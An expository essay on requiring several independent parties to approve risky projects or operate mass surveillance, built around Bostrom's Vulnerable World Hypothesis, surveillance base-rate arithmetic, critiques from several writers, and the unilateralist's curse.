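# Requiring several independent parties to approve or monitor dangerous technology

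## The proposal and the danger it is meant to meet

Multi-party approval is a way of controlling a dangerous activity by allowing it only when several parties, each free to refuse, have consented. A bank vault that needs two keyholders is a small example. Writers on catastrophic risk have proposed the same arrangement for risky technical projects and for surveillance systems strong enough to catch anyone preparing an act of mass destruction.

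The proposal about surveillance comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a long paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The proposal takes up one sentence near the end. But the consenting parties would control a system that can watch every person on Earth in real time, and most of the paper concerns why a civilization might come to need one.

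### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he credits to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent and cannot undo an invention. According to the EA Forum's entry on the hypothesis, an early form of it arguably appears in a speech Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

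To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Even if he and Albert Einstein had persuaded President Roosevelt, and the United States had banned nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. Others would have leaked the secret, and scientists abroad would have discovered it themselves.

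Confiscating the ingredients would have worked no better, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, live without electricity or glass, and submit to informers and police raids on their homes. In the pessimistic scenario, they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The physics ruled this out, but Szilard could not have known that in advance. In *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), an on-stage conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, Bostrom said that nobody can tell how easy a weapon will be to make until someone has done the research behind it.

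### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact wording, continued technological development will at some point give people a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He gives this condition three features:

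- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably detect and stop a destructive act before someone carries it out, even an act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

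Bostrom also defines "devastation", as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. By comparison, the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. The threshold is still well short of extinction. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to very drastic remedies. He thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept a good deal of it to avoid losing whole regions.

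### Four ways to be vulnerable

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but civilization would probably not last long if the same group could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

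In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives, usually states, have the means to devastate civilization and face incentives to use them. An example is a "safe first strike". If Cold War navies could easily have tracked each other's missile submarines, and nobody could have detected a missile launch, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unharmed. Each side would then have had reason to fear that the other was about to strike.

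In a Type-2b vulnerability, no single actor can do much damage, but a great many have incentives to act in slightly damaging ways, and the combined effect is devastating. The example is a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and emissions from driving and home heating raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.

Type-0 covers technologies that carry a hidden risk and, by default, cause unintended devastation when they are discovered. Bostrom's example is a high-energy physics experiment that sets off a reaction converting ordinary matter into "strange" matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analyzed this risk and put it at practically zero, but such analyses can be flawed. American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly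 assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

### Why policing and governance

Bostrom reaches his two general remedies by elimination. Halting technological development everywhere is unrealistic, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing particular lines of work, such as laser methods for enriching uranium, and speeding up protective technologies. This gains time but does not help much where protection is permanently harder to build than the weapon.

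Changing people's motives would, he estimates, reduce the risk only slightly. Halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to destroy civilization, would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people a future technology would require before civilization fell; it might be thousands, or it might be one. If the number required is equally likely to lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing people helps only if the requirement lies between the old and new totals. That gap is 0.3 of one order, or about 7 per cent of the range. For Type-2b, he imagines a private action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income and ruins civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of under 1 per cent would tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough to hold out for 2 per cent, this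 would help only if the saving fell between the two figures.

Each narrower measure also has a gap. Censorship cannot stop people from rediscovering the same knowledge independently. Controlling materials fails when they are already widespread, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught. One actor's caution does little if another is reckless.

This leaves preventive policing, which would close the gap at the level of individuals, and global governance, which would close it between states. Protection against a Type-1 technology mainly requires policing, while protection against a safe first strike mainly requires governance. A pathogen that could kill billions after a single malicious release might require both, since one state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

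Bostrom is looking for general remedies, so he sets aside measures that would each fail against some possible black ball, even though they may work well against a particular one. He accepts this, and suggests that practical efforts begin with partial protection in the fields that look most dangerous. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. He claims only that the two general remedies together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. Type-0 vulnerabilities are a difficult case because, by his definition, the people involved in such an accident would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the costs.

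### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon to show how much surveillance reliable preventive policing would take. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is intentional) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software relays the feed to an officer at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and human supervisors monitor the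 officers for abuse.

A footnote describes a variant in which citizens do part of the officers' job. The system would send an anonymized feed to 100 people chosen at random and forward the identifiable version to the authorities only if at least 10 of them thought it deserved investigation.

Bostrom estimates that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around US$140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not derive the US$140 from the price of any actual equipment, or state which measure of GDP he uses. Monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost about US$1.08 trillion. That was under 1 per cent of world output at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries, but somewhat over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. His broader point, that money alone may not prevent such monitoring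 for long, holds under either measure.

### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He treats its truth as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether stronger surveillance and global governance are justified on balance, so he does not recommend the Panopticon. Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a 2019 report in an Oxford student newspaper, presented him as arguing in favour of mass surveillance, but it also quoted his accurate remark that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

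He also leaves most of the opposing case out of the paper, saying that readers already know it, and warns them not to infer that the case is weak. The dangers he does list are serious. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority reach into every part of life, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In Amara's transcript of the TED conversation, he interrupts the discussion to stress the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both remedies.

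Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, it would theoretically be satisfactory for a single superpower to become dominant enough to impose stability on everyone else. The reason to require the consent of several parties therefore comes from fear of the power needed to impose stability, not from the hypothesis itself.

### Consent to watch and consent to act

A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, but a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it largely unused. This creates a risk of what he calls turnkey totalitarianism, in which someone quickly repurposes a system built for a narrow purpose for general repression. To reduce that risk, he suggests "structured transparency", which gives each party only the information needed for an agreed purpose. It includes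 a requirement that "multiple independent stakeholders must give their permission in order for the system to operate".

Bostrom thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job very well and is also "somewhat resistant" to misuse. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), which he wrote with van der Merwe for a general audience, repeats the suggestion but drops the "somewhat". Both versions add that whether this can be achieved in practice is a separate question, and in a note to the original, Bostrom names some ways it could go wrong. People might subvert the project while building it. Design flaws might come to light only after a period of normal operation. Or the system might work exactly as intended but inspire imitations elsewhere that lack its safeguards.

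Bostrom does not specify who the stakeholders are, how many of them must agree, what would make them independent, or whether they would consent once or continually. Independence looks especially hard to secure alongside his other remedy, effective global governance. Bostrom and van der Merwe define this as a world order with one decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a dominant state or a very robust system of cooperation, and they take no position on which is best. Under a dominant state, it is not obvious where independent stakeholders would come from.

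Bostrom describes *access permission*, the consent that a monitoring system needs before it may run or reveal data. Others have proposed *project approval*, the consent that a risky project needs before it may go ahead. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues give an example in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They consider dividing control over the "start switch" for training a large AI model, so that the chips would begin work only after every party had signed the job cryptographically. They compare this with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that more than one authorized person must help to open. They call the idea speculative and think that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

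Both rules require the consent of several approvers. Access permission restrains the people who do the monitoring, while project approval restrains whoever wants to run the project, including well-meaning people who have misjudged its dangers. When many such people can each act alone, one misjudgement is enough to cause the harm, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

A refusal also has nearly opposite effects under the two rules. Blocking a project forgoes whatever good it would have done, while blocking a surveillance system leaves anyone preparing an attack unobserved. For a sufficiently destructive and easy technology, Bostrom and van der Merwe consider it completely unacceptable for even one person to evade the network. A veto over access therefore protects the public from the authorities but exposes it to the apocalyptic residual. The approvers might also find this veto hard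 to use, since Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

Project approval has a different weakness: it reaches only projects that someone submits or that others can find, and a person building a weapon at home will not apply for consent. Approval could do more about a race between states or companies, where each would prefer to wait but fears that a rival will not. It helps against a pure Type-0 accident only if the approvers see a danger that competent and well-coordinated developers have missed. The approvers need information to do this, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* requires that everyone with a vote or a veto know the relevant features of the training run. A project approval rule may therefore need some monitoring too, and someone would have to decide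 who may see the results.

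## Deciding what can be watched

Approvers can refuse something only after somebody has noticed it. Before deciding who must consent, a designer has to work out what anyone could observe, and how early. Bostrom asks three questions about whether a state could intercept people preparing an act of mass destruction: how long it takes to put the technology to destructive use, how observable the steps are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. The answers depend on the technology, but he thinks it plausible that a state that made full use of 2019 surveillance technology could stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction.

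### Time, visibility and resemblance

In Bostrom's most extreme example, anyone can build a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. Software would have to detect the work, an officer would have to review the alert, and the police would have to arrive, all within a few hours. Requiring the officer to get several approvers' consent first would use up some of that time. A project that occupies five people for a year leaves time to deliberate and gives the authorities more chances to notice. If such a plot had an independent 5 per cent chance of being discovered each week, it would have a 93 per cent chance of being discovered within the year. The true figure would probably be lower, because a group that has hidden well so far is likely to keep doing so.

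How easily work can be watched depends largely on how much equipment, energy and space it needs. This is part of the case against laser enrichment of uranium. Bostrom argues that any method of making weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant would erode an important barrier to proliferation, and it would also leave inspectors less to find. Work done entirely on a computer leaves little physical trace, and encryption can hide it in transit. But the High-tech Panopticon, his imagined system in which everyone wears a camera, could get around encryption by recording what people typed and what their screens displayed.

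Better equipment helps less when dangerous activity looks like harmless activity. A person joining a battery to a piece of metal is probably repairing a torch. A laboratory developing a vaccine may take many of the same steps as one that intends to release a pathogen. If the two differ only in what someone intends to do next, a sharper camera won't reveal the difference, and the authorities must either wait for a later step or accept many false alarms.

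### What each vulnerability requires

Project approval can be enough when the dangerous activity is slow and easy to notice, and the people running it intend to obey the law. Bostrom's example of a Type-0 vulnerability, a high-energy physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet, meets these conditions. People would notice a large particle accelerator being built, and its builders need funding, so a committee could require its consent without monitoring anyone at home. Choosing the committee is harder. Bostrom points out that the people who allocate science funding may care more about satisfying their curiosity, and less about safety, than the public that pays. Approvers drawn only from the same field might share that preference.

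Rivalry can make project approval fail even when the project is enormous. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations which indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance and settling the matter had required ten more years of study. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. A committee with a veto over only the American project would have had the same fear.

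The "safe first strike" scenario is a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have incentives to do something devastating, and the approvers need to see what a rival is doing. A launch takes minutes and nobody can detect it, so inspectors would have to watch the years of construction beforehand. Bostrom's remedy is for a global authority to order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons, and to inspect them as intrusively as necessary to prevent anyone from rebuilding. States that refuse to join are a separate problem. The inspectors would visit reactors, factories and military bases. Bostrom doubts that monitoring citizens would help and thinks it could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations.

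An inspection system that revealed the positions of a state's missiles could help create the vulnerability to a first strike that it was meant to remove. In this scenario, a first strike is safe for the attacker partly because each navy can track the other's missile submarines. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period of the Cold War when the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. Inspectors would therefore need a way to count weapons without revealing their positions to a rival.

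In a Type-2b vulnerability, the harmful act may be as ordinary as driving to work, and nobody could pick out the dangerous drivers. Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario wouldn't require this, because dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up, governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and a few who escape make little difference. Governments can also act further up the supply chain, as they did under the Montreal Protocol when they restricted factories' output of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, to phase them out. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a "runaway mob" that grows as it goes and kills everyone it meets who refuses to join. The authorities would have to act while the mob was still small.

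### Chokepoints and common materials

Type-1 vulnerabilities differ greatly in how much monitoring they would require, often because of the ingredients needed to exploit them. A chokepoint is a material, machine or service that a dangerous project needs and that few suppliers provide. Where one exists, the authorities can watch it and leave most people alone. Christiano (2018) describes this approach in *Surveil things, not people*, which is concerned with a future where one person's share of humanity's resources would be enough to destroy the world easily.

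Plutonium is a good example of a chokepoint. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that a hardware store sold everything needed for a crude bomb except the plutonium compound and explosives. Taylor withheld the details, but another physicist, Peter Zimmerman, read the interview and worked out a design. With secrecy no longer much of a barrier, the obstacle was getting the plutonium compound. Nobody knew an easy way to make it, and governments controlled its distribution under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Energy was not an obstacle, since Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about US$50,000 at wholesale electricity prices.

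An item works as a chokepoint only if it is indispensable and few people can make it or find a substitute. It also helps if the item has few ordinary uses, since otherwise a plotter is hard to spot among thousands of other customers. Synthetic DNA and advanced AI chips meet these conditions to different degrees. A chokepoint can disappear when someone invents an easier process, so the people watching it have to follow research as well as sales.

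Glass, metal and batteries, the ingredients of Bostrom's "easy nukes", meet none of these conditions. If the steps are also quick and look innocent, only the person taking them can be watched. Bostrom mentions some measures short of monitoring everyone, such as putting cameras only on people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern", or barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment. Cameras would require knowing in advance who the dangerous people are, and barring suspects fails when the necessary items are common kitchen equipment.

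Universal monitoring is therefore the answer only in the fairly narrow set of cases where destruction is easy, the materials are common and no protective technology is available. Those are also the cases where monitoring would have to work best.

### Finding 8,000 people among 8 billion

Suppose one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to destroy civilization. Bostrom finds it plausible that the proportion is higher. In a world of 8 billion, that would be 8,000 people. A system that caught 99.9 per cent of them would miss 8. If it also flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag about 8 million innocent people.

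That is roughly 1,000 innocent people for each plotter caught, so anyone the system flagged would have about one chance in a thousand of being a plotter. When plotters are this rare, the ratio of innocent people to plotters is approximately

*false alarm rate ÷ (proportion of plotters × detection rate)*

or 0.001 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999) in this case. Better detection barely changes the ratio, because the detection rate is already close to 1. Only a lower false alarm rate, or a larger number of plotters, would reduce it much.

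Bostrom suggests that after losing a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people, and the false alarm rate would have to be 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the rate assumed above. He also imagines states detaining anyone who, according to a set of unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. The two figures agree, since a group whose members each had exactly a 1 per cent chance would contain 99 innocent people for each plotter.

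A false alarm rate also needs a time period. The Panopticon watches continuously, so if it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people *each day*, with errors falling at random, it would wrongly flag about 30 per cent of humanity at least once in a year. To keep that figure to 0.01 per cent, it could make no more than about one mistake per 3.65 million person-days of surveillance. The workload would also be a problem. Bostrom's variant, in which 100 randomly chosen citizens review each suspicious feed, would need 800 million viewings to deal with 8 million alarms. If that many alarms came every day, each person on Earth would have to review a feed about every ten days.

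A flag need not lead to an arrest, since an officer might ask a question through the device and be satisfied with the answer. If officers cleared 90 per cent of the innocent people whom the software had flagged, about 800,000 would remain, which would match Bostrom's ratio. But officers would also clear some real plotters by mistake. If they cleared 1 per cent of them, the total missed would rise from 8 to about 88. A second check that protects the innocent, such as a rule that several approvers must consent, can therefore let more plotters through.

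Whether even 8 misses would be tolerable depends on how much damage each missed plotter could do. Bostrom suggests treating several possibilities as roughly equally likely, from a technology that lets an average individual kill a million people to one that lets that person kill everyone. The table assumes that every plotter who escapes detection succeeds and that no two of them kill the same people.

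| Deaths each plotter can cause | Deaths if all 8,000 act | Deaths if 8 act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 billion | 8 million (0.1 per cent of humanity) |
| 10 million | Everyone | 80 million (1 per cent) |
| 100 million | Everyone | 800 million (10 per cent) |
| 1 billion | Everyone | Everyone |
| Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |

Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, is now about 1.2 billion deaths. Without monitoring, deaths from all five technologies would exceed it. With monitoring, deaths from the first three stay below it, although 800 million deaths might well cause the long economic collapse that Bostrom also counts as devastation. Deaths from the last two still exceed the threshold, and with the last technology, one missed plotter is enough to exceed it. The system would have to catch about 99.9999 per cent of plotters to have a 99 per cent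 chance of missing none.

It would also be hard to know whether a system was catching even 99.9 per cent of plots. Real plots are too rare to test the system, so the operators would have to stage attempts. They would need about 3,000 staged attempts without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate was below 0.1 per cent. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of plot the testers had thought of.

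### Is the danger growing?

All these figures assume a technology that nobody has yet invented. The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of that assumption when Bostrom released a version of his paper in 2018. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he noted that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage with guns, germs, computers and other means, but said he had yet to see anyone show data with that trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. Sandberg's index of weapons' theoretical lethality rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle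 were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons required large support teams.

The support teams also matter for the designer, because a weapon that needs many people is easier to notice. A reader objected beneath Hanson's post that thieves do not pay to build a weapon or employ the team that maintains it. This is a reason to guard existing weapons, which is another task for a chokepoint.

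Nielsen offers the best reply to the argument from past trends, though he does not address it to Hanson. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to split carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. Their records before then would have shown no trend. Nielsen's point is that people usually find dangerous weapons through better understanding rather than by chance, so a long quiet period is little evidence about the next discovery.

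This shows that such a discovery is possible, but it gives no reason to think it likely. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", as lawyers say. Very unlikely scenarios can be used to argue for more governance or for less, and he doubts that anyone can reliably weigh them against each other. He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites policymakers' response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. Bostrom would answer that waiting for proof is also risky, since it might leave no time to build a surveillance system. Hanson's doubts apply most strongly to universal monitoring, where everyone would lose their privacy because of a mistaken forecast, and less to a chokepoint, where the burden would fall mainly on a few suppliers and their customers.

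### How many people would do it?

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brewer (2022) questions how many plotters there are. She separates groups that would use mass destruction to achieve some goal, which a government might negotiate with, from those that want destruction for its own sake. The second kind are much rarer, and she expects them to be less competent and less well connected. Only those who also have the knowledge and the means pose a threat. She notes that causing terrible harm already seems fairly feasible and some people want to, yet it keeps not happening. She infers that it must be harder than it looks, the people who want it are less capable than others fear, or existing prevention works better than people realize.

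One reply is that Bostrom's hypothesis already assumes the usual defences have failed. As a commenter on another forum critique, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, pointed out, a black ball of this kind is by definition available to many actors and devastating by default. Brewer's observation about the present is then evidence that nobody has yet drawn such a ball, but not of how people would behave after one is drawn. Bostrom adds that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

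Her doubt about numbers still affects the arithmetic. Suppose only one person in 100 million, or 80 people worldwide, would act. The same system would then probably miss none of them, but it would still flag 8 million innocent people, or about 100,000 for each plotter. Keeping to Bostrom's hundred per plotter would require a false alarm rate of 0.0001 per cent. If plotters are that rare, universal monitoring is more likely to stop them all but much harder to justify to the people it wrongly accuses.

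Brewer mainly concludes that universal surveillance is probably a bad idea even if the hypothesis is true. She begins with an almost perfect system, run by good people and democratically accepted by the whole world. She argues that even this system would discourage unusual ideas and might erode trust. She then removes these assumptions one at a time. For instance, a system with gaps could give the public a false sense of security and make governments less willing to pay for other defences. Someone who puts enough weight on avoiding extinction could accept all these drawbacks, but only if the system greatly reduced the risk, which seems a demanding condition given the table above.

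### Mapping the dangers in advance

The astronomer Milan Ćirković wants to reduce the need for monitoring by finding the dangerous technologies first. Bostrom mostly treats invention as drawing balls at random from an urn, although he suggests that some balls might have a texture that hints at their colour. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that technologies grow out of one another through steps that engineers can describe. He proposes a map like the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show how one invention leads to another. Researchers could mark the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares the researchers to a car mechanic, who can know which groups of parts are likely to fail without knowing every part.

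Ćirković answers the objection that the map would be impossibly complex by saying that people have often declared things impossible shortly before someone did them. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Ćirković concedes that such examples do not prove that anyone can draw the map, but he places the burden of proof on the sceptic, which seems too generous to the proposal. Nielsen's magnesium planet suggests a more specific difficulty. Fire would not have appeared on the inhabitants' map until they understood combustion, and after that anyone who read the relevant branch could have lit a fire.

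A good map would also be dangerous to publish. Nielsen compares some technologies to the demons in folk tales that appear when someone speaks their true name, and Zimmerman's bomb design shows how little information an able reader may need. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can create information hazards, or risks from spreading true information. A less detailed map could still be useful. It might identify a material that several dangerous projects would need, without explaining how to carry out any of them. That material could then be a chokepoint worth establishing early.

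### Shrinking the apocalyptic residual

Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of people who would want to destroy civilization. He claims that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of these people, so opposing totalitarianism and deradicalizing its victims would make the world safer. He calls this radicalization the "Ye Wenjie effect," after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. He supports the claim with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarian movements, but he does not estimate how large the fraction is.

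The best reply is Bostrom's calculation that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk only slightly, and the table supports it. With 4,000 plotters the system would miss 4 instead of 8, and the same two technologies would still devastate civilization. Ćirković suspects that even a Type-1 attack would need some minimum number of people acting together. If so, a smaller residual would help more, and plotters who had to find one another would also be easier to catch. Bostrom sees more promise in working on motives when few people have the means. During the first years of a dangerous biotechnology, when only specialists in certain laboratories could use it, screening applicants for those jobs more closely could reduce the risk appreciably and give governments time to prepare other measures.

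Ćirković's argument is stronger as a warning about surveillance itself. He describes a vicious circle in which stronger monitoring gradually leads to totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and so seems to justify still more monitoring. If this doubled the residual to 16,000, a system with the same 99.9 per cent detection rate would miss 16 people. A technology that let each of them kill 100 million could then cause 1.6 billion deaths, or 20 per cent of humanity. That would pass Bostrom's threshold, which the smaller residual did not reach. Parties deciding whether to switch on such a system would have to estimate how many new plotters it might create, as well as how many it would catch.

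## Setting how many parties must agree

Any consent rule will sometimes let a harmful project through or stop a good one. Requiring more parties to agree stops more harmful projects, but also more good ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem that justifies requiring more than one party at all.

### When any one party can act

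Suppose twenty countries can each cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost a degree. All twenty may want what is best for the world, but the country with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and its estimate is probably too optimistic. Economists describe a similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overvalued the item. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to believe that a few rabbits would do little harm.

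In the paper's model, *N* agents each want to carry out a project only if it would do more good than harm. They do not know its true value, *V*. Each agent's estimate is *V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, a harmful project (one with a negative *V*) looks good to any given agent with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one agent goes ahead is

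*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If ten agents each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a harmful project, the probability *P* that at least one of them goes ahead with it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The paper's example uses normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a project whose true value is −1. One agent would wrongly approve it 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five.

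The mathematics of the curse also applies when any one party can *block* a project. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest mistake about the common good. If ten approvers with vetoes each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good project, they will block it 65 per cent of the time. Giving everyone a veto therefore replaces the risk that one party wrongly goes ahead with the risk that one party wrongly refuses.

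### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that the agents share their information and reasoning. But the agents may not know who else is able to act, and sharing the information may itself be dangerous. People can also still disagree after hearing all the same evidence.

Agents who cannot talk to one another can still allow for the curse. Each should ask how good the project is likely to be if everyone else has decided against it, because one agent's decision to go ahead changes the outcome only in that case. In the paper's example, the true values of projects are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors in the agents' estimates. With two agents, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it is above 1.

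Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that people who hold vetoes should make the opposite adjustment. By symmetry, one of four veto holders in the example should refuse only if their estimate is below −1. This advice seems dangerous when a project could destroy a civilization. The example assumes that terrible projects are no more common or extreme than wonderful ones, which few people would assume about pathogen research. Also, if every approver suppresses moderate doubts because the others seem calm, the others' calm stops being good evidence. The fully rational solution can be awkward too. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* derives an equilibrium in which agents who think that publishing a paper would be beneficial decide at random whether to write it, a procedure that a safety committee would have trouble explaining to the public.

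A simpler remedy is for the agents to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even letting the tallest agent decide would lift the curse, since the tallest agent is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist, but it would not protect against that agent's mistakes. A majority vote does better because it follows the median estimate, so one very optimistic agent cannot determine the result. In the example with five agents and a project worth −1, a majority would wrongly approve it about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when anyone can act alone.

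Someone must still decide who votes. If only parties able to carry out the project can vote, the result may be too favourable, because some others will have thought the project a bad idea and so never developed the ability. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a country that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The other countries might reasonably exclude it, but that would not stop it from going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues leave both questions open.

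### Has acting alone usually been a mistake?

Past cases give some reason to doubt that fewer people should act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* supports this objection with a concession from the 2016 paper that it is not clear the world would have been better if people had followed the advice to conform. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They add that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to push them in a useful direction.

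Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks many institutions already manage the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule can pass it on without worrying much about being too optimistic, because later testing exists to find side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, under-regulated activities and new technologies, where society has no such safeguards. This also seems the right way to limit the historical objection, because a society can learn from most bad ideas after somebody has tried them but may not survive trying a black ball.

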